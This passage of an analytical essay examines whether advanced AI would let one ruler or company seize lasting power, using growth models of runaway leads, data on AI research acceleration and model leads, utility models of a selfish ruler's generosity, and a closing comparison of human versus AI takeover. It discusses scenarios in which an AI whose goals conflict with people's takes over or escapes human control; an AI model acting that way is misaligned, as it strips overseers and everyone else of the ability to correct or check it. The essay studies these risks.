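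Herd's two ranges together leave almost no room for mediocre futures, partly because he counts a future as good if those who live in it, and many of the most thoughtful people alive now, would highly approve of it. That is a much lower standard than a mostly-great future, since a ruler could meet it and still keep most of the galaxies for his own projects. Herd grants that a future in which only part of the resources served everyone might be a moral tragedy compared with the best one, but he thinks it would be an enormous victory compared with extinction or permanent tyranny.

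The choice of standard can reverse the comparison. Suppose that one ruler has a 95 per cent chance of creating a world that people approve of, and that the plural alternative has a 90 per cent chance of ending in extinction. If value is linear in resources, the ruler's pleasant world might achieve 0.5 per cent of the best possible value, while a plural future that survived might average 7.5 per cent, the middle of MacAskill's range. The expected values would be:

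One ruler: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 per cent

Many powers: 0.10 × 7.5 = 0.75 per cent

The plural outcome has the higher expected value despite its very poor odds. If a pleasant world is worth 80 per cent of the best possible one, as a bounded theory might imply, the ruler's expected value rises to 76 per cent, while the plural outcome's can't exceed 10. In both calculations, the ruler's failure, which has a 5 per cent chance, is worth zero. If that failure meant deliberate cruelty on a huge scale, it could outweigh everything else. Herd might also reject the 0.5 per cent figure, because he sees a substantial chance that a ruler would eventually choose something close to the best future.

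### Between one ruler and everyone

Herd thinks sharing control of one AI system among a small group would probably be safer than giving it to one person. If five people decided by majority and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being vicious, the chance of a vicious majority would be about 0.1 per cent. But if any one of them could push the others aside, the relevant risk would be that at least one was vicious, which is about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single ruler. The AI would therefore have to refuse orders from any member who tried to take over.

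Defence might also keep pace with attack. Herd's opponent in a 2026 debate argued that the capability needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising, because the world's defences improve along with everyone else's technology. Other people's AI could design a cure for an engineered virus, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons would be easier for governments to detect. Herd replied that defence would have to succeed against every kind of weapon, including those nobody has thought of yet, and that a single exception could be fatal. He is right that one exception could kill a great many people, but it wouldn't necessarily let the attacker take over, because a weapon that destroys cities doesn't by itself give anyone control of the survivors' computers and armies.

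AI can also be shared without giving everyone a system that will do anything. Companies already let the public use powerful models while blocking some dangerous requests. A more powerful system could work the same way, with rules that many people had a say in and safeguards that prevented any company, government or thief from secretly changing them. Ordinary people would get most of the benefits without being able to use it to build a superweapon. The hard part would be protecting the safeguards from the people who operated the system.

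Several powers could also check on each other without appointing one of them to watch the rest. Herd suggests that encryption might divide control of a surveillance system among many parties. AI whose workings anyone could verify would answer a narrow question, such as whether a site was building a weapon, and keep everything else it saw private. If this worked, it would provide the enforcement that Bostrom wants from a singleton without giving anyone the powers of a sole ruler. It would be easiest to set up while advanced AI still needed huge data centres that inspectors could find and count, and harder once the same work could be done in a basement.

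## How large a lead would be needed, and how large leads are

Inspections, treaties and alliances against a leader all take time to arrange. How much time rivals would have depends on whether a small lead grows. Hanson expects leaks and trade to keep the strongest competitor close to the rest, while Bostrom's scenario needs one upload to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. A simple growth model can produce either outcome, depending on the value of a single number.

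### When a small lead grows

Let *A* be an agent's ability, such as the intelligence of an upload or the quality of a company's best AI model. Suppose that it grows at this rate:

dA/dt = g × A^(1+k)

The constant *g* is the growth rate at the start, when *A* is 1, and *k* describes how each improvement affects the speed of the next. A more able mind is better at improving itself, but it has already made the easiest improvements. If these two effects cancel out, *k* is zero and ability grows by the same percentage every year. If the first effect is stronger, *k* is positive, and a *k* of 0.5 raises the growth rate by 41 per cent each time ability doubles. If the second is stronger, *k* is negative, and a *k* of −0.5 cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent with each doubling.

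Now suppose a follower goes through the same stages a fixed time later. If *k* is zero, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's never changes. For example, if ability doubles every four months, a leader who is four months ahead will always be twice as able as the follower. If *k* is below zero, the ratio shrinks towards 1, even though the follower stays the same number of months behind. If *k* is above zero, the ratio keeps growing until the leader reaches a physical ceiling.

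The table shows the leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's, when growth starts at 100 per cent a year (compounded continuously) and the follower is three months behind.

| Time since the leader started | k = −0.5 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 18 months | 1.16 | 1.28 | 2.25 |
| 21 months | 1.15 | 1.28 | 4 |
| About 4 days before the end of year two | 1.14 | 1.28 | 676 |

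In the last column, the leader's ability after *t* years is:

A = 1 / (1 − t/2)²

After two years, the denominator reaches zero and the leader's level goes to infinity. The follower has had only 1.75 years, so it is at 1 / 0.125² = 64 times the starting level, still far behind the leader.

Real growth would stop at some ceiling, though. If the ceiling were 10,000 times the starting level, the leader would reach it about a week before the end of the second year, and the follower would reach it three months later. The leader would be more than ten times as able as the follower for only about three and a half months. A much higher ceiling would make the gap far larger, but that period would still last less than four and a half months. So even a runaway lead is temporary in this model, unless the leader uses it to stop the follower. To rule the world, the leader would have to turn greater ability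 into a decisive strategic advantage within a few months.

A lead can also widen even if *k* is not above zero, if something else speeds everyone up. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a forum post about countries that adopt AI late, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a four-month lead would rise from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16, and then stay at 16.

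Infinite growth may also be harder to achieve than the equation suggests. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent economic models make it look too easy, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a fixed date. It stresses how long each trip around the feedback loop takes. Suppose *k* is still 0.5, but the growth rate can change only once every three months because each new version takes that long to build and test. After two years, the leader would be at about 70 and the follower at about 22, making the leader only three times as able. Three months later, the leader would be eight times as able.

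### Whether AI speeds up its own progress enough

No uploads exist to study, so research on the likely value of *k* is about AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in 2025 that soon after AI could do all the work of AI research, it would be possible to run many times more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would jump, but it might not keep accelerating, because the artificial researchers would also use up the easier discoveries sooner. Forethought argued that the feedback from better AI to faster research could outweigh this effect.

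*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the speed and size of such an explosion. The size depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which Davidson and Houlden estimated using interviews about how much more efficient than a human brain software could become. One of the two researchers later agreed with a reader that their uncertainty about the limit was far wider than the range in their simulations, and that they should have given more probability to very dramatic explosions. The model therefore provides little evidence about how high the limit is.

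Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it corresponds to a *k* above zero. It requires that:

return to research × extra research per point of ability × points of ability per unit of efficiency > 1

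Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so keeping progress steady has required doubling effort with each doubling of efficiency. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 tests. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For AI to supply the extra effort by itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double the amount of research done, which is about 15 per cent more research for each point.

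The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas the 15 per cent threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

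Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency is rising tenfold a year. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which AI has already passed on Anthropic's figure. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. The evidence favours a *k* below zero for now, but changing one input could reverse that.

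AI progress doesn't have to slow down when *k* is below zero, because companies keep hiring researchers and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI could not yet sustain this pace by itself, and a leader in this position would still depend on outside suppliers, as Hanson expects.

### Why the feedback might grow or stall

Each point has probably been contributing more over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), say that the effect of better AI on the speed of new discoveries is the most uncertain link in the loop, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

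The companies' own measurements point in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write whole files. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, an Anthropic model made better decisions than human researchers about what to do next in AI research 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to an OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

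Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI. We would expect use to rise if AI were becoming more valuable to them, but it is much weaker evidence of how many additional discoveries AI produces. An engineer who adds eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as much progress, and a company that spends a hundred times more on AI may be getting less from each dollar.

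There is also evidence that AI agents mostly find the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that agents take the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public project whose contributors had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4 per cent, but the models made only small contributions. The test dates from July 2026, before the release of some stronger models.

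Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose that training a model has two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. If that step became free, training would cost half as much, and AI could improve it no further. Experiments could be another bottleneck, since a thousand artificial researchers with too few chips would have to wait to run them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

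An acceleration might also be confined to a few skills. Programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically, so AI can practise them almost without limit, while other abilities may depend on data that is slow to collect. If a leader's AI became a hundred times better at training AI but only slightly better at running factories, winning a war or persuading a general, the leader would still be far from being able to take over. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they allow that a narrow system might discover methods that improve everything else.

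### How long leads have lasted

Leads among top AI models have mostly been short so far. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

Companies have led for longer than individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before another OpenAI model, o1, overtook it, and together they kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says several leads would be somewhat longer under a stricter rule. But a rival can be nearly level without ever taking first place. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0 against 161.3,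 a difference far too small to matter.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how soon everyone else catches up. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. If each point makes researchers 9 per cent more productive, an 8-point lead would roughly double their productivity. That would help a company a great deal, but wouldn't let it defeat the rest of the world.

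Other comparisons give longer lags:

- *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. It also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, which would matter more to a takeover than most of what the index covers.
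- Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have been behind American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

None of these lags suggests that one company is about to pull far ahead of the others. But they all compare models that the public can use, and Epoch AI warns that the leading companies don't always release their most capable ones. Willison guesses that spending by OpenAI's researchers jumped in late July because they had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which would mean they had it more than a month before customers did. The public figures would still give the right gap if every company held its models back for the same time, but a company that kept its best model for itself could be much further ahead than anyone outside knew.

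Followers have also been able to learn from the leader. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, or hire people who know how the better model works. Both would be harder if the leader stopped selling access to its model and replaced its staff with AI.

### Whether rivals would stay as close during an acceleration

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two views of what happens to an early lead. On the first, rivals invest, imitate and move their resources to where they are most useful, so the lead erodes as it has with past technologies, and only the speed is uncertain. On the second, advanced AI lets the leader strengthen its own position until rivals can no longer compete. The growth model describes the second view when *k* is above zero, but it leaves out imitation, which would shorten the follower's lag.

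Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If growth keeps accelerating after AI reaches human level, a country that starts slightly ahead could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The main objection is that its technology would spread. A commenter on the piece replies that leaks and spying would become much rarer during an acceleration. Once AI did all the sensitive work, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get a job there. The commenter thinks a lead of a few months would be enough for this.

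That reply may be right about employees, but knowledge can also leak in other ways. Rivals might steal the model itself, or make the same discovery independently because they were working on the same problem with similar AI. A commenter is confident that more advanced AI would stop such thefts, but that is hard to test before such AI exists.

The source of the acceleration would also matter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish an explosion driven by software alone from one that also improves chip technology, and from a full-stack explosion that includes chip production too. They expect the first to concentrate power in one company or country, because software needs no new factories. A full-stack explosion would involve many industries and countries, each of which could slow the leader down or demand a share. They also think each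 type could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, so those limits might not stop a leader soon enough to protect anyone else.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast training efficiency has improved since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Companies could also run a randomised trial that gives some teams a newer model than others and compares how much research they complete, which would replace engineers' own estimates of their productivity. An easier method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If only doubling both made a large difference, a shortage of chips could hold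 back even a very large number of artificial researchers.

Independent evaluators would need to test each company's best unreleased model on the same date to measure the leads themselves. If they did this regularly, they could compare the gap in months with the gap in points. Epoch's index rises by about the same amount with each doubling of computing power, so steady exponential growth in computing power should keep both gaps roughly constant. If followers stayed four months behind while the gap in points kept widening, progress would be accelerating. Comparing that acceleration with the growth in chips and staff could show whether AI was responsible.

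Rivals might not recognize a runaway lead until late. In the example with a *k* of 0.5, the leader is only 2.25 times as able as the follower after 18 months, with six months left before its growth runs away. A one-off improvement or a large purchase of chips could also produce a gap of that size, and rivals who waited to find out the cause would use up some of those six months.

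## What a self-interested ruler would do with more than it can use

If nobody stopped the leader in time, one selfish person could own far more than anyone has ever found a use for. A palace, perfect health and a thousand years of entertainment would take up a small part of one planet, while civilisation may be able to reach 20 billion galaxies. If the ruler ran out of things to want for himself, he might leave the rest for better uses, and the future would then lose very little because of his selfishness.

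Forethought explains why people hope a self-interested ruler would spend its surplus on others. Most people care about themselves and at least a little about others, but selfish wants usually weaken faster as they are met. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, and a hundredth adds almost nothing, while a cure helps the millionth patient as much as it helped the first. Someone who keeps getting richer will therefore reach a point where he would rather spend the next dollar on others, even if he cares about them only slightly. With enough wealth, he would spend almost all of it on them.

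### How a faint wish could direct almost everything

Suppose that a ruler owns 10 billion units of resources, keeps *c* units for himself and gives *a* units to others. He chooses the split that makes this total as high as possible:

ln(c) + a/1,000,000

The logarithm makes his selfish wants *satiable*, because each extra unit he keeps adds less value than the one before. His concern for others is *linear*, so every unit he gives them adds the same one-millionth. When he has c units, keeping another adds 1/c, which falls to one-millionth once he has a million. He therefore keeps a million units, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and gives away the other 99.99 per cent.

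With less than a million units, the same man would give nothing. With 2 million he would give half, and with 10 million he would give 90 per cent. On this model, a person's stinginess at an ordinary level of wealth is weak evidence of how much he would give if he owned a galaxy.

But even if his wish to help others is faint when he is poor, it far outweighs his self-interest by the time he owns everything. Living on a million units instead of one adds only about 13.8 to his total, while the units he gives away add nearly 10,000. He would accept dropping from a million units to one if that somehow produced 14 million more for others, which is 0.14 per cent of what he started with. Few people with a mild wish to help would accept that trade.

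His concern for others might also fade. If he wanted everyone now alive to be healthy and rich, he would have only about eight billion people to help, and they would soon have everything he wished for them. Suppose that his concern is logarithmic too, with a fiftieth of the weight of his selfish wants:

ln(c) + 0.02 × ln(a)

The ruler would then give away about 2 per cent of his resources, however rich he became. He would direct most of the universe's resources to others only if his concern for them stayed as strong at a scale where nearly all the people who could benefit don't exist yet.

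### Selfish wants that never fill up

The hopeful result also assumes that every selfish want is satiable. Now give the first ruler one more selfish want, which is linear and has a weight of *b*:

ln(c) + b × c + a/1,000,000

| Weight of the linear selfish want, in millionths | Units he keeps | Share he gives to others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 2 million | 99.98% |
| 0.9 | 10 million | 99.9% |
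| 0.99 | 100 million | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1 billion | 90% |
| 1 or more | All 10 billion | 0% |

Almost nothing changes until the two linear wants are nearly equal, and then others lose everything. It would be very hard to tell in advance which want was stronger, and the ruler himself might not have known. When he had only a thousand units, his satiable wants would have been a thousand times stronger than his concern for others, so his behaviour would have revealed very little about either linear want.

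Forethought sees nothing incoherent about linear selfish wants and gives several examples. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might collect galaxies just to own them, or want more and more shrines to his own image, knowing they benefit nobody. Some wants could grow stronger as he satisfied them, as when a collector cares most about the last piece of a set.

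Some of these wants would use up the universe faster than others. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the energy the Sun gives off in its lifetime could run one for more than 10³⁵ years. A ruler who wanted one long life would need another star only if he cared about what happened after that. He could use more energy by making his mind larger or faster, but copies and monuments are easier ways to fill a galaxy.

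The desire for rank is different because it depends on what other people have. Two rivals who each want the larger collection of galaxy-sized artworks could use everything they own to build it, and neither would be satisfied for long. A sole ruler has already won, so he might lose interest. If he still wanted to stand far above everyone else, the easiest way would be to keep them poor, and he would leave the galaxies he didn't need empty so that no one else could become great there.

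### What self-interest means for someone with copies

Copies matter most here, because they can turn a satiable want into a linear one. Suppose that the ruler divides his 10 billion units equally among *n* copies of himself, that each copy's life is worth the logarithm of its share, and that he adds these lives together:

n × ln(10,000,000,000 / n)

The total is highest when each copy gets about 2.7 units, which allows about 3.7 billion copies. Each unit then adds about 0.37 to the total, roughly 370,000 times as much as it would add if he gave it to others. So he gives others nothing, even though no single copy wants an unlimited amount. The copies don't live especially well, since each gets only 2.7 units and a life in this example is barely worth having at one.

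If he cared about the average life instead of the sum, one copy would be best, and he would again give away 99.99 per cent. If he wanted copies only as insurance against death, a few in safe places would be enough. So what happens to nearly everything could depend on how one person values copies of himself, a question that people without copies never have to answer.

Derek Parfit held that psychological connection is what matters in survival. In his best-known case, surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with that person's memories and character. The original person can't be identical to both patients, because they are two people, and there is no good reason to pick one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, we would say that the original person had survived. Parfit thought it absurd to treat a double success as a failure, since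 the original person is connected to each patient as closely as he would have been to a single survivor.

That gives an egoist a reason to care about his copies as he cares about himself tomorrow, but not much reason to want more of them. The case shows that dividing isn't as bad as dying, but it leaves open whether two survivors are better than one. Many people would pay for a backup, but it is hard to see what a selfish man would gain from the three-billionth copy, whose pleasures the original would never feel. Philosophers would also disagree about whether exact duplicates having the same experience added any pleasure at all.

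Parfit also argued that the connection comes in degrees, and that it need not be irrational to care less about a future self who has few of one's memories and aims. Suppose that the connection halves every century and the ruler's concern falls with it. An endless life would then matter to him only as much as about 144 years at full strength:

100 / ln(2) ≈ 144

His wish for a longer life would have a limit after all, and so would his wish for copies if they became less like him as they lived. But an upload could prevent much of that change by keeping its memories intact or restoring saved versions of itself. The same technology that let a superorganism keep its members loyal could stop a selfish ruler from losing interest in his own distant future.

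A universe full of the ruler's copies would not necessarily be a waste. Forethought considers the view that only wellbeing matters and that anyone who has a truly good experience can recognise its goodness directly. If so, self-interested people might converge on the best experiences, and a ruler who filled galaxies with copies of itself enjoying them could come close to the best feasible future. Forethought sees some merit in both parts of this view but is not confident in either.

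Even on that view, the ruler may be unable to have the best experiences and remain himself, much as a bat couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. An egoist has no selfish reason to create joys that only some other kind of mind can have. The future would lose less to his selfishness if he had a loose idea of what counts as himself, because he could change a great deal in pursuit of something better and still regard the resulting life as his own.

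### What people do with money they don't need

In the closest thing to a direct test of whether people's wants have a limit, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life" (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*). People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery, from $10,000 to $100 billion (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). Every prize had the same odds, so nobody had a reason to settle for less than they wanted. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8 and 39 per cent, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

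The people who wanted as much money as possible don't fit neatly into either of the model's linear types. They were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, but they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values, and they cared more about power and success. Also, people want $10 million when money can't buy a second body or another thousand years of life, and the same people might give a much larger figure if it could.

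Real billionaires have mostly kept their money. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. If it earned 5 per cent a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, which is 6 per cent of that income and 0.3 per cent of their wealth. According to a 2025 Forbes ranking reprinted by Graphic Online, the richest Americans' lifetime giving equalled 4.6 per cent of their wealth, and 40 per cent of them had given away less than 1 per cent. The 25 leading American philanthropists had given far more, but their total was still only 14 per cent of their combined wealth at the end of 2025, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*. Fortune (2026) reports that billionaire wealth grew by 16 per cent that year, so a billionaire whose fortune grew at that rate could have given away a tenth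 of it and still finished the year richer.

Forethought says that wealth correlates very little with the share people give, and that within rich countries the correlation might even be negative. Other evidence is somewhat more favourable to the rich. EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020) summarises a study by Jonathan Meer and Benjamin Priday, who used surveys of 10,665 American households taken every other year from 2000 to 2016. Every income group gave on average between 1.44 and 2.01 per cent of its income, as the model predicts if concern for others fades as fast as selfish wants do. The surveys included almost nobody with an income above $2 million, but rougher figures from tax records suggest that households making $2 million to $5 million gave 3.44 per cent, and those making $10 million or more gave about 8.6 per cent.

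Meer and Priday also looked at how the same household's giving changed as it got richer, which avoids comparing different sorts of people. When its income rose about 17 per cent, from $60,000 to $70,000, it gave roughly 26 per cent more. When its wealth rose by a third, from $150,000 to $200,000, it gave 9.8 per cent more. Giving therefore grew faster than income but slower than wealth, though a household that gains wealth often gains income too.

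People disagree about how generous the rich are largely because some measure giving against income and others against wealth. In an older survey reported by Minnesota Public Radio, families worth $1 million to $5 million gave 3.5 per cent of their income, while those worth $100 million or more gave 57 per cent. The 57 per cent figure is weaker support for the hopeful argument than it looks, because the richest families' average gift was $5.5 million, at most 5.5 per cent of their average wealth. Very rich people often report little income because they don't sell the shares and property that make them rich. A ruler who owned the world would have no salary to compare his gifts with, so the share of wealth is the better guide.

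Billionaires who have given little so far may intend to give later. *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy* (Steuerle, Bourne and colleagues, 2018) compared what wealthy Americans gave while alive with what they left at death, by matching 36,889 estate tax returns filed in 2007 with the same people's income tax returns for the previous five years. Nearly all of these people had given something to charity while alive. At death, when they had no further use for the money, most of those with less than $50 million left charity nothing, even when they had no spouse to provide for. Those who did leave something left many times more than they had given in their last few years, although giving earlier would almost always have saved tax.

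People with more money than they could ever spend are the closest real example of a ruler with a surplus. Their money went mostly to family and other chosen heirs, and even the generous ones tended to keep control of it until they died. An upload need never die, so it might never give up control of its surplus.

Experiments with windfalls give more encouraging results, on a much smaller scale. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports on 200 people in seven countries who received $10,000 each from a pair of wealthy donors. They spent an average of more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on gifts to charity. Half had to share their spending decisions on Twitter and half kept them private, but both groups were about equally generous, so concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain the result. However, the spending counted as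 benefiting others could include dinner for friends, and people who have just received a gift from strangers may feel obliged to pass some of it on.

*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports another experiment, in which 516 people decided what share of a lottery prize they would donate if they won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000. As the prize grew, people donated more money but a smaller share, about 20 per cent of the €1,000. The number who gave half stayed about the same, while the group who gave everything disappeared. If selfish wants faded faster than concern for others over this range, the share should have risen.

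MacKenzie Scott received a much larger windfall, $38 billion of Amazon stock, in her 2019 divorce. Hello!'s *7 top philanthropists in America* reports that she has since donated more than three-quarters of her shares, and according to Quartz (2026) she had given away $26.2 billion by the end of 2025. Some people do respond to enormous wealth as the hopeful argument predicts, though the Forbes figures suggest that few do.

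All of this evidence comes from people who own a small part of one planet. If selfish wants run out somewhere above a few hundred billion dollars, the data understate how much a ruler with far more would give away. But these people also have neighbours who can praise or shame them and governments that reward giving with tax relief, and they can't buy copies of themselves. Those differences make the data overstate how much a ruler would give. The figures do count against the idea that wealth reliably leads people to give away most of what they own, but they can't show what would happen at a scale where all spending depends on which want fades most slowly as it is satisfied.

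### If the ruler cares about nobody else

A ruler with no concern for others might still leave most of the universe unused, but only if additional resources eventually stopped benefiting him entirely. With the logarithm in the worked example, each additional unit benefits him less but never stops benefiting him. Raising his share from a million units to 10 billion would add 9.2 to the 13.8 he already had, so he would keep everything for the sake of small improvements. If instead nothing beyond the first million units made any difference to him, he would have no use for the other 99.99 per cent, and its value would depend on whether he let other people use it.

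The ruler would have nothing to gain by letting others settle what he can't use, since people without power have little to offer him in a moral trade. Even a tiny downside could therefore lead him to refuse. If he thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the settlers would come back and overthrow him, he would be better off refusing. The same fear could lead him to take resources he would never use, just to keep others from turning them into weapons.

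The ruler might fear settlers less if they were far away. Because the universe is expanding, settlers who went far enough could never return, however powerful they became, so he could let them have the most distant galaxies at almost no risk. Galaxies close to home would be more dangerous to give away. He could also insist that the settlers' machines obey him, but then he could withdraw his permission whenever he wanted.

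A very small amount of goodwill could also be enough. A ruler with no desire to help strangers might still say yes to an old friend, or find it unpleasant to refuse people who asked politely for something he didn't want. This needs less goodwill than the worked example, because he only has to let others have the surplus and doesn't have to put effort into using it well. On a theory where value has a ceiling, letting people settle even a few galaxies might preserve most of the future's potential value.

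On a linear theory, much would still depend on the people who received what the ruler didn't keep. If he divided it among everyone alive, each person would own more than two galaxies and would face the same choice he had faced between satiable and linear wants. Some of them would probably care about the distant future and could trade with the others for more galaxies. The result would resemble a plural outcome, with one ruler strong enough to punish anyone who used threats. But if he didn't care what happened in those galaxies, he would have no reason to check whether anyone there was using threats.

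## Who would take power, and whether secure power would change what they want

A ruler's generosity would depend on what he wanted before he took power, so it matters who is likely to take it. Very few people are both willing and able to seize the world, and those who are would be unusual. Whoever succeeded would then spend a very long time in circumstances nobody has ever experienced, and might become a different person.

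### How seizing power selects for bad character

Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent, and that a malevolent person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to become sole ruler. The chance that the ruler is malevolent is then:

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17 per cent

Seth Herd guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most other beings, but agrees that such people are over-represented in positions of power. If exactly 1 per cent were, his upper estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome would fit sadistic people being about 11 times as likely as others to take power. Three traits that psychologists call the "dark triad" could produce a multiple like this. They are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Someone with these traits may want power more than others do, lie more easily to get it and feel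 less guilt about the people they hurt.

Herd also notes that people often gain power because others trust them. Politicians and company directors need supporters, but a person with obedient AI might need hardly any. The selection would be weaker if decent people were also willing to take over. Herd expects many would be, once an AI they trusted told them that the alternative was probably extinction or a permanent dystopia. In that case, the ruler's character would depend mostly on who got the opportunity.

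Malevolent rulers could also differ greatly from each other. A callous one might ignore everyone else and leave most of the universe empty, while a sadistic one would want people to hurt, and could cause more suffering the more resources he had.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes a stricter view than Herd does. It describes a dilemma about AI that is at least as capable as a human. If the AI's goals conflict with ours, it may take over. If people can control it, they gain more concentrated power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. Anyone who accepts both halves of this dilemma has to ask which takeover would be worse.

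### A human ruler or an AI ruler

Tom Davidson (2025) compares human and AI takeover in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough. He tentatively leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares the average human with AI. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still learn during their lives that selfishness often benefits them. AI developers can choose which behaviour to reward, and they can monitor a model far more closely than parents can monitor a child. Davidson finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and expects future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

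Experiments with older models give him some support. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. But the winnings were of no use to the model, and models differ. In a game about helping strangers, played over many generations of AI agents, those based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those based on GPT-4o ended up refusing to help each other.

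Davidson also has doubts about extending the trend to future models, which may spend most of their training on programming, games and research, with software scoring the results. That would reward an AI for steady progress and for avoiding anything unnecessary to the task, which could prepare it poorly for deciding what to do with a galaxy. He suspects that an AI trained for counselling or teaching would be kinder than one trained for logistics. Developers might narrow that difference by training programming models in simulated companies, where the models would have to treat colleagues and customers well.

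Comparing the average human with the average AI isn't enough, though, because neither ruler would be typical. Davidson argues that carrying out a takeover suggests bad values, and potentially worse ones in an AI, because we know less about what AI might want. Most people like friendship, games and love, so the range of human values is fairly familiar. The range for AI could be much wider, leaving more room for very bad values.

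He then corrects this argument, saying that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it wants in the long run. Someone with excellent goals might take over because they were sure of achieving them. A takeover by AI would therefore show that developers had failed to make it accept human control, but they might still have given it some good values.

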